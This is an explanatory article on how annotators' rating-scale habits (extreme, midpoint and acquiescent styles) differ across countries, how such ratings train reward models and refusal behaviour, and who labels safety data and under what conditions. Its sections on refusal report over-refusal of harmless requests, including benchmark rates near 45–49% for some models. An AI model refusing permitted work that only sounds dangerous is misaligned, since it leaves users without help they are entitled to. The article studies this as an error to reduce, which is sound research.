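# Response styles of international annotators and their effect on learned refusal behavior

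## What response styles are and how safety training uses ratings

A response style is a person's tendency to favor certain points on a rating scale regardless of the question. Two people with the same opinion can give different ratings because one often uses the ends of the scale and the other rarely leaves the middle. Survey researchers have studied response styles since at least the 1930s, mostly in questionnaires about personality and attitudes, and have found that they differ between countries as well as between individuals.

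Companies that train large language models, the programs behind chatbots, pay annotators to rate or compare the models' outputs and to judge which ones are harmful. Many of these annotators live far from the developer and work through outsourcing firms. Their judgments become training data that shape which requests a model refuses. If annotators in different countries have different habits in using the rating scale, a model could learn from that difference as though it were a disagreement about harm.

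### The three styles and what they are not

Extreme response style is the tendency to choose the end points of a scale, such as 1 and 5 on a five-point scale. Midpoint response style is the tendency to choose the middle, here a 3. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, so an acquiescent person may agree both that an answer is rude and that it is polite. Some people tend to disagree instead, which *Response biases* (Wetzel, Böhnke and Brown) lists as a separate style. Researchers have not settled whether extreme and midpoint responding are two habits or opposite ends of one. *Distinguishing Between Models for Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles* (Schoenmakers, Bolsinova and Tijmstra, 2025) notes that researchers model them both ways, and that the choice affects how well a model can detect and correct for them.

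According to Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas's *Response Styles in Survey Research*, acquiescence raises the average rating, midpoint style pulls the average toward the middle and reduces the spread, and extreme style mainly increases the spread. Response styles can also create spurious correlations. The review cites a consumer survey in which health consciousness correlated with ethnocentrism at 0.28, although theory gave no reason to expect a relationship. The correlation fell to 0.02 once the researchers controlled for response styles.

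Response styles can appear even when questions are clearly worded. In *Response styles in factual items*, He and van de Vijver (2016) studied the answers of 152,514 adults in 22 countries to factual questions, such as how often they did something, on a scale from "never" to "every day". They found response styles in these answers, and the differences between countries partly resembled those in surveys of attitudes.

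Annotator severity, which is distinct from response style, is how harshly an annotator rates on average compared with others rating the same items. A severe annotator reports more harm for mild and bad outputs alike, while an annotator with an extreme style rates bad outputs as worse and mild ones as milder.

Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that other people approve of. Unlike response styles, it depends on content, because a person has to read and understand an item before adjusting the answer to win approval, as Wetzel and colleagues point out. For example, an annotator who thinks an answer about sexual health is fine may mark it harmful because a supervisor might object, but use the scale normally when the subject is malware.

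Careless answering involves no preference for any part of the scale. The answers may look random, or they may repeat a sequence such as agree, disagree, agree, disagree. Carelessness can be hard to distinguish from a response style in practice, since someone who clicks the midpoint every time to get through a queue leaves the same record as someone with a very strong midpoint style. *The GAB-A*, which presents a questionnaire on gender stereotypes for adolescents, flagged people who gave identical answers to every item or agreed with more than 90% of the statements. Such rules find suspicious records but don't establish what caused them. Data collected over time are more helpful. Wetzel and colleagues cite research in which extreme style and acquiescence stayed fairly stable within the same people over eight years, which is hard to attribute to temporary carelessness.

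### Three simple indices

The oldest way to measure a response style is to count how often people choose certain answers. The extreme index is the share of answers at the end points of the scale, and the midpoint index is the share at the middle. The simplest index of acquiescence is the average answer over pairs of statements with opposite meanings. Primi, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills*, used 54 such pairs with Brazilian school students and averaged the answers before reversing the negative statements. A student who used the 1–5 scale evenly would answer a pair with 5 and 1, 4 and 2, or 3 and 3, and would average 3.

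Take an invented annotator who reads five model outputs and rates two opposite statements about each, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Output | Statement | Rating | Opposite statement | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It is harmful | 5 | It is harmless | 2 |
| 2 | It is clear | 4 | It is confusing | 3 |
| 3 | It is accurate | 5 | It is full of errors | 1 |
| 4 | It is rude | 2 | It is polite | 5 |
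| 5 | It is too long | 3 | It is brief | 5 |

Five of the ten ratings are a 1 or a 5, so the extreme index is 5/10 = 0.5. Two are a 3, so the midpoint index is 2/10 = 0.2. The ratings add up to 35, so the acquiescence index is 35/10 = 3.5, half a point above neutral.

The first row shows why it is useful to have annotators rate the opposite statement too. The annotator gave "harmful" a 5, the strongest possible rating, but gave "harmless" a 2, which is only a 4 for harm when the scale is reversed. The two ratings also help separate acquiescence from severity. A more severe annotator would rate "harmful" higher and "harmless" lower, leaving the sum about the same, whereas a more acquiescent one would rate both higher.

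The three numbers have to be interpreted differently. Acquiescence has a neutral value of 3, at least if the paired statements are opposites. Extreme style has no natural neutral point, as Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Extreme Is It Anyways?*, so an index of 0.5 is meaningful only in comparison with other people's. They tested whether people differ in this tendency at all by fitting statistical models to 1,457 datasets from PISA, the international survey of 15-year-old students. When they compared all the models directly, one that included extreme style fitted best in every dataset. Unlike paid annotators, these students had nothing at stake, but it would be surprising if a habit this common were absent among annotators.

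Counting has other weaknesses. If all five outputs had been instructions for making weapons, honest harm ratings of 5 would have looked like an extreme style, so researchers prefer items on unrelated subjects. Ten ratings are also few. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite a recommendation of 10 to 14 items for each style in studies devoted to response styles. The indices can also overlap. Some researchers measure acquiescence as the share of "agree" and "strongly agree" answers, but He and van de Vijver warn that every "strongly agree" then also counts as extreme. Four of the five agreeing answers from the annotator above would count toward both styles.

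### How a rating becomes training

Learning from human feedback usually starts with a model that can already follow instructions. Developers collect prompts, have the model write outputs, and ask annotators to rate the outputs or choose between them.

The developers then fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single score. They adjust it so that its scores are close to the annotators' ratings or, if the annotators compared outputs, so that the preferred output scores higher. For comparisons, they usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers one output to the other.

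Developers train the main model last. It writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because otherwise training can settle on odd, poorly written text that scores well. Nobody checks most of these scores by hand, so whatever the reward model learned from the labels also affects answers to prompts that no annotator saw. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly, but the labels still determine which answers training favors.

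A developer can combine several scorers. For harmless prompts, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages a score from a reward model that favors helpful answers with a score from GPT-5-mini, a language model that checks whether the answer is a refusal.

Replacing human annotators with a language model does not eliminate response styles. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared the survey answers of 37 models with those of a human sample. The models' share of endpoint answers was 0.22 lower on average and their share of midpoint answers was 0.17 higher, while acquiescence differed little. The surveys were workplace-style questionnaires, not harm ratings, so the figures may not apply to safety work.

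Annotators give their judgments in four common formats. In the examples below, a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. Answer A lists the combinations and explains the fumes they produce, and answer B is a refusal.

| Format | What the annotator does | Example label |
|---|---|---|
| Safe/unsafe | Puts one answer in one of two categories | A is "safe" |
| Graded harm scale | Rates one answer from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful) | A gets a 1 |
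| Choice between two answers | Picks the better answer, sometimes with a tie allowed | A over B |
| Choice with stated strength | Picks the better answer and says by how much | A is "much better" than B |

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, connect the first two formats with different kinds of workers. Trained raters follow detailed guidelines and mark an item safe or unsafe, while crowd raters give their own view on a graded scale. Unlike a safe/unsafe label, the graded scale records how bad an item is. It is also more open to the influence of response styles, since a two-way label has no midpoint for raters to choose.

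An annotator who is equally harsh on two answers will still pick the same winner, so Wetzel and colleagues conclude that forced choices between answers eliminate leniency as a uniform effect. Annotators can still disagree about which answer is better. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators chose between two responses or called them equal, and human annotators agreed with each other on only 62.7% of 500 comparisons. Asking annotators how strongly they prefer an answer also reintroduces a rating scale, with "much better" at its ends and "about the same" in the middle.

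### Refusal and over-refusal

A refusal is a response in which the model declines to do what the user asked. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* counts a response as a refusal if it turns the user down directly, with a phrase such as "I'm not allowed to answer that question". It also grades responses on a scale from 1, a direct answer, to 5, a refusal that blocks even safe related requests or scolds the user. A 2 is a hedged answer that leaves out key details. A yes-or-no count of refusals can miss such answers, although they may help the user little more than a refusal would.

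Over-refusal, or false refusal, is refusing a harmless request. The typical case is a request that merely sounds dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", where the user wants to stop a computer program and no snake is involved. (The top grade on the 1–5 scale above also carries the name "over-refusal", but it describes how sweeping a refusal is, and a model could earn it on a request that deserved refusing.)

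Under-refusal, the opposite of over-refusal, is complying with a harmful request. A developer can eliminate either error by making the model refuse every prompt or comply with every prompt, but only by maximizing the other error. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) considers a model that rejects every prompt, which is perfectly safe by one measure but useless. Researchers therefore report both the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses and the share of harmless prompts that it refuses.

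Safety data has to teach a model both to refuse harmful requests and to help with harmless ones. If annotators saw only dangerous prompts and always preferred the refusal, the reward model could score well on their labels by rewarding refusal everywhere. It also needs harmless prompts, especially ones that look dangerous, with labels that rank the helpful answer first. Even then, the two are hard to balance. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* describes how safety training that raises the refusal of toxic prompts can also raise the refusal of harmless prompts that resemble them. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of models that take spoken input, found over-refusal rates of 48.8% for Qwen3-Omni and 45.4% for MiMo-V2-Omni on harmless queries written to sound harmful.

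A high over-refusal rate doesn't prove that annotators gave harsh or unusual labels, because the rate can also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. In the same test, changing the system prompt could noticeably change one model's over-refusal rate.

A response style can affect refusals only if its influence carries through several steps. The annotator gives a label, the label trains the reward model, and the reward model's scores push the main model toward refusing or helping. Mishra and colleagues warn that response biases can spread into datasets and training objectives and lead to the refusal of benign requests, but they measured only the first step, how different groups of people use a harm scale. No published study appears to have followed a country's response style through all of these steps.

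## How response styles differ between countries in survey research

Comparing response styles between countries is difficult because people in different countries may also hold different opinions. If Greek shoppers choose "strongly agree" more often than German shoppers, they may use the scale differently, or they may like the product more. Checking the ratings against outside facts can help separate these explanations. Van Herk, Poortinga and Verhallen (2004) did this in *Response Styles in Rating Scales*, using marketing surveys from Greece, Italy, Spain, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Acquiescence and extreme style were both more common in the Mediterranean than in northwestern Europe. The ratings also did not match national consumer statistics or people's reports of what they did, which suggests that real differences in opinion did not fully explain the pattern.

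### The main comparisons

Baumgartner and Steenkamp (2001), in *Response styles in marketing research*, used large, representative samples of consumers in 11 European Union countries. They found that the effect of response styles on a questionnaire score depends on the share of reversed items and on how far the average answer lies from the middle of the scale. Acquiescence cancels out when half the items are reversed. If answers center on 3 out of 5, an extreme style pushes some up and others down, so the average barely moves. If most people answer 4, the same style mostly turns 4s into 5s and raises the average.

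In a wider comparison published in 2005, Johnson, Kulesa, Cho and Shavitt counted endpoint answers in 19 countries. They also measured acquiescence in 10 countries by counting how often people agreed with both of two opposite statements. Smith, Vignoles and colleagues (2016) recount in *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles* that acquiescence was higher in poorer countries and in those with more collectivist cultures, where people put more weight on belonging to a group.

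*What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017) summarizes a study of 26 countries published in 2006. People in northern and western Europe agreed less and disagreed more than people in southern Europe and most of Latin America. Russians and Poles disagreed often and seldom chose the midpoint, while Bulgarians and Lithuanians did the reverse, so eastern Europe had no single style. Japan had the least agreement and the most midpoint answers of the 26 countries.

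*Lost in translation?*, by Courtright and Pashupati, describes a survey by the market research company Research Now of 20,000 people in 10 countries. It covered eight topics, including materialism, advertising and the acceptability of lying. In each country, about 500 people answered on each of four scales, with 4, 5, 7 or 10 points. Brazilians and Mexicans gave the most extreme answers, followed by Indians, Russians and Chinese. Japanese respondents gave significantly fewer extreme answers and more midpoint answers. The company published the order of the countries but no effect sizes, so the size of the gaps is unknown.

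These studies all asked people about their own attitudes or behavior. *The Effect of Response Style on Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 20 Countries* (Mõttus, Allik and colleagues, 2012) used a task closer to annotation. In 22 samples, 2,965 university students read short descriptions of 30 imaginary people and rated how competent, orderly or self-disciplined each person was. The five-point scale had opposite descriptions at its ends. Everyone rated the same text, apart from translation and changes to the characters' names, so differences between samples could not come from differences in the people they rated.

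The researchers then calculated the share of endpoint answers among all answers except the midpoint, and counted midpoint answers separately. The table shows 10 of the 22 samples.

| Sample | Extreme index | Midpoint index |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Germany | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Japan | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Beijing | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| United States | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Benin | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| South Africa | 0.68 | 0.14 |
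| Philippines | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Burkina Faso | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Changchun (China) | 0.72 | 0.14 |

Across all the students, the averages were 0.64 for the extreme index and 0.12 for the midpoint index.

### China, Japan and the "East Asian" style

Researchers often describe East Asians as moderate in their use of rating scales. Mõttus and colleagues cite a 1995 study in which American students chose the ends of the scale more often than Japanese and Chinese students did. Harzing's 26-country study partly supports this description. Respondents in mainland China and Hong Kong chose few endpoints and many midpoints, but those in Taiwan fell between them and the much more extreme respondents in Malaysia and India.

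In the 10-country test, however, China was among the countries with more extreme answers. Courtright and Pashupati use the contrast between China and Japan to warn against assuming that neighboring countries share a style. The ratings of imaginary people suggest that styles may also differ within China. Hong Kong had the lowest extreme index of the 22 samples, Changchun had the highest, and Beijing was near the middle. The Changchun students read a different Chinese translation from the others, which may account for part of their score, but the Hong Kong and Beijing students read the same translation and their indexes still differed by 0.15.

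Japan's reputation for moderation is better supported, but only for endpoints. In Mõttus and colleagues' study, Japan had the fourth-lowest extreme index, but its midpoint index was 0.13, close to the average and slightly below that of the United States. Japanese respondents may therefore prefer the midpoint when they describe themselves but largely lose that preference when they judge somebody else.

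A group may also be reluctant to use one end of a scale but not the other. In *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale*, Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people across a Chinese and an English sample to rate how empathic a computer system was, using sliders from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The two samples gave equivalent ratings to a system that behaved empathically, but the Chinese participants rated a system that did not substantially higher than the English participants did. Reluctance to give very low ratings would produce this pattern, whereas an ordinary midpoint style would also have lowered the ratings of the empathic system. The researchers prefer a different explanation, that people in different cultures interpret a lack of empathy less consistently than its presence, but average ratings cannot show which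 explanation is right.

### Variation within and between countries

Most of the variation in response styles is between people in the same country. In Mõttus and colleagues' data, the sample a student belonged to explained 8.2% of the variation in the extreme index and 5.7% in the midpoint index, after adjustment for age and sex.

Smith and colleagues found a larger share, with between 25% and 28% of the variation in acquiescence and extreme style occurring between groups. They surveyed 7,122 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 countries, defining the groups by region, ethnicity, religion or status. Part of the gap between the two studies probably comes from the questions. Smith and colleagues asked about people's own beliefs, values and community life, so a group with unusually strong convictions would look like a group with an extreme style. Their participants were also more varied than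 a sample of university students.

Response styles overlap between countries, so an annotator's country is a weak predictor of how that annotator uses a scale. If the extreme index follows a bell curve in each country, with the averages and spreads that Mõttus and colleagues report, a random Filipino student would have a higher index than a random German student about 70% of the time, and a higher index than a random American student about 55% of the time. For Changchun and Hong Kong, the widest gap in the study, the figure is about 80%.

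Averaging over many people cancels out individual quirks but not a shared tendency. In the extreme index, 8.2% of the total variation lies between samples and 91.8% within them. Each sample had about 135 students, so averaging reduces the individual part to 91.8%/135, or about 0.7% of the original total. The between-sample part stays at 8.2%, about twelve times as large.

Students in the same study also rated their own conscientiousness, and samples with a higher extreme index tended to rate themselves as more conscientious (a rank correlation of 0.70). Adjusting individual students' scores for response style changed almost nothing, with the old and new scores correlating at 0.98. When the researchers adjusted the averages of the 22 samples, the old and new averages correlated at only 0.68. Hong Kong rose 11 places in the ranking, while Malaysia and Changchun each fell 7. Mõttus and colleagues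 concede that the cause could run the other way, with life in a very conscientious society leading people to judge others in starker terms. They think this is less likely, since careful people should be slower to make extreme judgments on limited information.

National averages also hide differences between ethnic groups. In Harzing's 26-country study, Malaysians of Chinese descent differed significantly from Malays in response style and generally fell between Malays and respondents in China and Hong Kong.

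### Countries where developers often outsource annotation

Developers often outsource annotation to countries such as India, the Philippines, Kenya, Nigeria, Colombia and Venezuela. The evidence on these countries is uneven.

India has the most consistent results. It ranked third for extreme answers in the 10-country test, after Brazil and Mexico, and Harzing also found many endpoint answers and few midpoint answers there. The Philippines had an extreme index of 0.70, the fourth highest of the 22 samples but only 0.03 above the American figure. That gap is about a sixth of the typical difference between individual students.

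The evidence for Colombia is only indirect. Researchers there took part in Smith and colleagues' study, but the analysis covers what predicts response styles across all 55 groups and does not rank countries. Brazil and Mexico score high, and Harzing found high acquiescence in most of Latin America, so similar response styles are plausible in Colombia and Venezuela.

None of the rankings described here gives a figure for Kenya, Nigeria or Venezuela, and filling the gaps with figures from nearby countries would be risky. Students in Benin, which borders Nigeria, had an extreme index of 0.68, but Nigerians may not score similarly. The gap between Beijing and Hong Kong was larger than the whole range across the mainland African samples, from 0.65 in Mali to 0.71 in Burkina Faso. University students may also differ from the people who take annotation jobs.

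### Proposed causes

Collectivism is the most common explanation for acquiescence. Smith and colleagues divided collectivism into several parts, asking people whether they valued harmony, were open to influence from others, saw themselves as similar to others, and felt connected to them. On ordinary agree/disagree questions, acquiescence was higher in cultures that favored harmony, similarity and openness to influence, but connection to others made no difference. The results fit the idea that disagreeing, even with a printed statement, feels impolite or unusual in some cultures.

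Collectivism explains extreme response style less well. Smith and colleagues cite a 2008 study of business managers in 38 countries that found more extreme answers in individualist cultures. Yet Brazil, Mexico and India, which researchers usually class as collectivist, gave the most extreme answers in the 10-country test. Smith and colleagues' own data favor a narrower explanation, because extreme answers were more common among people and cultures that valued being the same person in every situation. People who value this may see a moderate answer as failing to take a position.

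The evidence on power distance, the degree to which people accept unequal authority, is contradictory. Harzing's summary links higher power distance with more acquiescence and more extreme positive answers, whereas Johnson and colleagues linked lower power distance with more acquiescence. *An Examination of Acquiescent Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Research* (Fischer, Fontaine and colleagues, 2009) reports that findings also conflict on uncertainty avoidance, a culture's discomfort with ambiguous situations, with both positive and negative relationships to acquiescence. Johnson and colleagues had only 10 countries in their analysis of acquiescence, and with so few, one or two unusual countries can reverse a result.

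Another proposal is that respondents in many East Asian samples avoid endpoints because of dialectical thinking, a habit of accepting contradictions and looking for a middle way between opposing claims. Mõttus and colleagues consider this one of the more plausible explanations, but could not test it because too few of their countries had data on dialectical thinking. The explanation would also have to account for the results from Changchun.

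Schooling and income are linked to response style, at least among individuals. The research that Fischer and colleagues review links acquiescence with less education, lower social status and older age. Henninger and Plieninger (2020) report in *Different styles, different times* that education, intelligence and occupational status seem to reduce extreme response style, whereas the effects of age and gender vary from study to study. Differences in schooling could therefore make two countries look culturally different. But they can't be the whole explanation, because Mõttus and colleagues found clear differences between countries even though everyone in their study was at university.

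Personality may matter more than cultural dimensions for extreme response style. *Personality, culture and extreme response style* (Klar, Costello and colleagues, 2022) compared statistical models that predicted this style from both, and adding personality improved the models most. This fits the finding that most of the variation lies within countries.

### Answering in a second language

Many annotators rate English text in English although it is not their first language. Harzing has studied how answering in English instead of a first language affects survey answers in several projects. In each, students in the same country received either an English questionnaire or one in their own language, and could not choose which.

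Harzing (2004), in *Does Language Influence Response Styles?*, compared answers to English and native-language questionnaires in 14 countries. The average answers differed significantly between the two languages in 25 of 51 comparisons on cultural values, 16 of 34 on the characteristics of an ideal job, and 5 of 21 on reasons for choosing a university course, a more neutral subject. One explanation is cultural accommodation, in which people who answer in English drift toward values they associate with English speakers. Harzing had already adjusted each person's answers to remove differences in scale use, so these figures show that language can change the opinion a person reports. They are not evidence about response styles, despite the paper's title.

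A second explanation does involve response style. People who are unsure of a language may choose neutral answers because they don't trust their understanding enough to give a strong one. *Rating versus ranking* (Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues, 2009) cites evidence from the 26-country study, in which people with better English gave more extreme answers and fewer midpoint answers. Such caution would also make countries look more alike in English than in their own languages, and Harzing's summary reports that they do.

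If annotators behave in the same way, those with weaker English would use the middle of a harm scale more often, regardless of their country's usual style. This could partly hide the extreme style that surveys find in India or Brazil. But language can't explain all the differences between countries. In Mõttus and colleagues' study, students in Switzerland, Senegal and Burkina Faso read the same French text and had extreme indices of 0.64, 0.69 and 0.71. French is a second language for most people in Senegal and Burkina Faso, so if second-language caution were the only cause, the Swiss students would have had the highest index.

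Translating a scale can also change how strong its labels are. Harzing and colleagues cite a study that asked people to rate the strength of certain words numerically. English speakers gave "good" a 74 and "very good" an 87, while the Japanese equivalents received 91 and 101. Japanese raters may therefore avoid the top category simply because its label is stronger in Japanese.

### Do survey habits carry over to judging text?

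Survey respondents describe themselves, while annotators judge text, usually under written instructions. Survey findings apply to annotators only if people keep the same response habits when the task changes.

Good evidence suggests that extreme response style carries over in part from one set of ratings to another. Mõttus and colleagues divided 30 descriptions of imaginary people into two halves and found that students who often chose endpoints in one half also did so in the other, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.59. They also compared the students' ratings of the imaginary people with their ratings of themselves. The correlation for the extreme index was 0.26 among individuals and 0.71 among the 22 samples. How often a country's students choose endpoints in self-ratings therefore predicts fairly well how often they do so, on average, when rating other people, but the same prediction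 for an individual student is weak. The self-ratings contained only six items, which may have weakened the correlation among individuals.

Midpoint style carried over less, with a correlation of 0.15 among individuals and 0.35 among samples. With only 22 samples, the sample-level correlation could be due to chance.

Smith and colleagues compared response styles across two question formats. Participants answered 19 agree/disagree items, then also read 21 short portraits of people and rated how similar each person was to themselves. Those who gave extreme answers in one format tended to do so in the other. However, acquiescence in one format had little relation to acquiescence in the other, and different traits predicted it in each format. For example, people who saw themselves as self-reliant were less likely to agree with statements but more likely to say that a portrait resembled them.

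Estimates of how stable acquiescence is differ between studies. A 2004 analysis by Smith, which the later paper summarizes, compared countries' acquiescence across large surveys and found correlations of 0.5 to 0.7. Fischer and colleagues compared 18 measures, from anxiety and self-esteem to the fairness of employers, and found an average correlation of 0.096. Some of this gap comes from the method, because a country's average on an anxiety questionnaire reflects how anxious its people are as well as how readily they agree. The low figure therefore probably understates how stable acquiescence is.

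In Smith's 2004 analysis, the acquiescence scores from one survey did not match the rest. That survey had asked people to rate how others in their society behave. Harzing and colleagues suspect that the wording of the scale was responsible. The mismatch came from the parts of the survey that used opposite words, such as "tough" and "tender", at the ends of the scale, while the parts with agree/disagree questions showed the usual pattern. If Harzing and colleagues are right, acquiescence should matter more when annotators say whether they agree that "this answer is harmful" than when they choose between "safe" and "unsafe".

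Labeling the ends of a scale with opposites may, however, encourage extreme answers. In a later study that Harzing's summary describes, Chinese, Australian and German participants read about an employee's behavior and rated it on a 10-point scale from typically Australian to typically Chinese, then rated the employee's performance from low to high. They used the ends of the scale more often for behavior than for performance. Participants who had studied cultural differences also gave more extreme answers about behavior, probably because they felt surer of themselves, but not about performance. Training could similarly make annotators more decisive on the questions it covers without changing their other response habits.

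The number of points on a scale also affects response styles. Harzing and colleagues compared a five-point scale with a seven-point scale in 16 countries. On the longer scale, midpoint answers fell from 21.2% to 13.2% and endpoint answers from 28.2% to 23.2%, and countries differed less on both. The balance between agreeing and disagreeing hardly changed. The comparison is imperfect because undergraduates used the shorter scale and older business students used the longer one a few years later. Courtright and Pashupati, who gave different scales to separate groups in the same survey, also found fewer extreme and midpoint answers on seven- and ten-point scales. Minusa, Matsumura and colleagues (2024) found that people still differed in response style when they repeatedly used a slider to report on their health.

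An extreme style, then, is the survey habit most likely to carry over to safety annotation, while acquiescence should depend heavily on how the developer words the question. Unlike paid annotators, the students who rated imaginary people had no detailed guidelines telling them what counted as a 4, and no supervisor comparing their answers with a colleague's. Guidelines might reduce differences between countries by giving everyone the same thresholds, or annotators might fall back on their usual habits whenever the guidelines leave room for judgment. A direct test would compare how the same annotators use the scales in a survey and in a harm-rating task, but none of the cross-national studies described here did this.

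## Who labels safety data and under what working conditions

Research on national response styles can help explain safety labels only when researchers know where the annotators come from. AI developers published some of this information until about 2023 and have disclosed much less since.

### OpenAI's early annotators

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, gives one of the fullest accounts of who labeled a model's training data. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Nineteen of them, fewer than half, answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, with 5% each for Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan and Zimbabwean. These percentages fit 18 answers,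 which would mean four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person of each other nationality.

OpenAI had run a similar survey for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Its 21 respondents were more likely to be white and American, although 30% were Filipino.

In the best-known case of outsourced safety labeling, workers in Kenya labeled toxic text for OpenAI, as Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. In November 2021, OpenAI began sending a Kenyan outsourcing firm tens of thousands of text snippets, some of which described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in detail, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya*. BigDATAwire reports that the lowest-paid labelers earned $1.32 to $1.44 an hour after tax, depending on seniority and performance.

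The Kenyan labels were used to build a content filter for ChatGPT. A filter can block text without changing the model, so any response style in these labels would have affected users through the filter rather than through the reward model.

### Vendors and countries in 2025 and 2026

The people who label data rarely work directly for the company whose model they help train, according to *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), by the Dutch research organization SOMO. Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should Be Held Accountable* reports SOMO's finding that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 outside suppliers of data work. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), by the German development agency GIZ, describes a workforce concentrated in poorer countries. Many workers in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan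 Africa have contracts that are short or cover only a single small task.

Counts of data workers can include people who don't label safety data. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores employers on working conditions, studied Sama, which has more than 3,000 workers in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda. They label and check data and evaluate models for clients in fields such as self-driving cars, retail and agriculture. Sama stopped moderating harmful content in March 2023, but Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that other Kenyans still do moderation and AI training.

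Some annotators live in rich countries. Raters in the United States work on Google's products for the contractors Telus and GlobalLogic, according to the American union CWA. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man in Brighton, England, who answered an advertisement to train language models shortly before starting a PhD in literature.

The workforce behind a model can also change quickly. According to SOMO, Google ended its contract with Appen in 2024 and moved the work to new suppliers. Appen's workers had been training the model now called Gemini. In 2025 Google cut ties with Scale AI after Meta announced it would buy 49% of the company. Even a careful study of the response styles of Google's annotators in 2023 might not describe the people who labeled its data in 2025.

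Annotators on published research projects are easier to identify than commercial ones, but may not resemble them. *SEA-Guard* (2026), a project to detect harmful text in Southeast Asian languages, hired 32 graduate students at $18 an hour. Ten spoke Indonesian and only two spoke Filipino. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) hired 50 students at the same rate, 15 of whom spoke Thai. Sama's lowest monthly salary in Kenya was about $238 in August 2025, which a SEA-Guard annotator would earn in roughly 13 hours.

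### What developers disclose

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined the public documents up to August 2025 for six language model families from five companies. The table shows what the documents contained about the people who gave feedback.

| Developer | Early information | Later information |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 40 contractors, with a survey of nationality, age and education (2022) | None from GPT-4 onward |
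| Anthropic | Crowdworkers in the United States, 68% of them white (2022) | Hires through "several data work platforms" (2024) |
| Meta | Screening tests for Llama 2, but no numbers or countries (2023) | Vendors supply some of the data (2025) |
| Google | Considers diversity of gender, age and ethnicity in some projects (2023) | No numbers or countries |
| Alibaba | None | None |

Most of the OpenAI contractors who gave a nationality were not American, while all of Anthropic's contractors that same year lived in the United States.

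Chalkidis suggests several reasons for the decline in disclosure. Companies may want to protect trade secrets, their reports now focus on new abilities such as reasoning and using tools, and models generate more of the training data.

### What safety datasets record

Public academic and industry datasets have a similar gap. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, followed citations from well-known safety datasets and searched major conferences for papers mentioning culture, datasets and safety. They found 1,062 candidate records, but only eight datasets included both demographic information, such as age and gender, and geographic information about the raters. This leaves researchers with little data for comparing countries. The share of safety datasets with adequate records can't be calculated from these figures,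 because many of the candidates may not have been safety datasets.

| Dataset | What people judged | Raters | Countries | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | Safety of generated images | 636 | Residents of the UK and US, born in 10 or more countries | Not balanced by culture |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in generated images | 379 | 10 or more | Each culture rated its own items |
| PRISM | Safety of chatbot conversations | about 1,300 | 10 or more | People rated their own conversations |
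| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 119 | US, India | Crossed |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | 10 or more | Not balanced by culture |
| D3 | Offensive text | about 4,300 | 10 or more | Crossed |
| CREHate | Toxic text | about 1,000 | Australia, UK, US, Singapore, South Africa | Crossed |
| Severity | Severity of harmful topics | about 1,400 | Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Philippines, Turkey, US, Vietnam | Crossed |

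In a crossed design, people from different groups rate the same items. Otherwise, Brazilians might give higher harm ratings than Americans simply because they saw worse material. None of the eight datasets had raters balanced by both culture and demographics, so a difference between countries could partly reflect the raters' age or ethnicity. Saakyan and colleagues later adjust for demographics statistically.

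### Why nationality can mislead

An annotator's nationality, country of residence and country of upbringing can differ. AFP (2025) interviewed Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who labels data for five platforms from Medellín, Colombia. One dataset might record Fuentes as Venezuelan and another as Colombian. If people learn response styles at school or from those around them, the country where someone grew up may matter more than their nationality or where they live now.

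Saakyan and colleagues point out that crowdworkers with more than one nationality may report whichever brings higher pay. The researchers therefore prefer country of birth to nationality. They also prefer country of birth or longest residence to current residence, since a recent immigrant may not have adopted local habits. Only two of the eight datasets recorded birth, residence and nationality.

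A vendor's address is an even weaker guide to where its workers are. Fairwork's *Tinkogroup Final Report* (2026) assessed a company based in Estonia whose remote workers are mostly in Ukraine.

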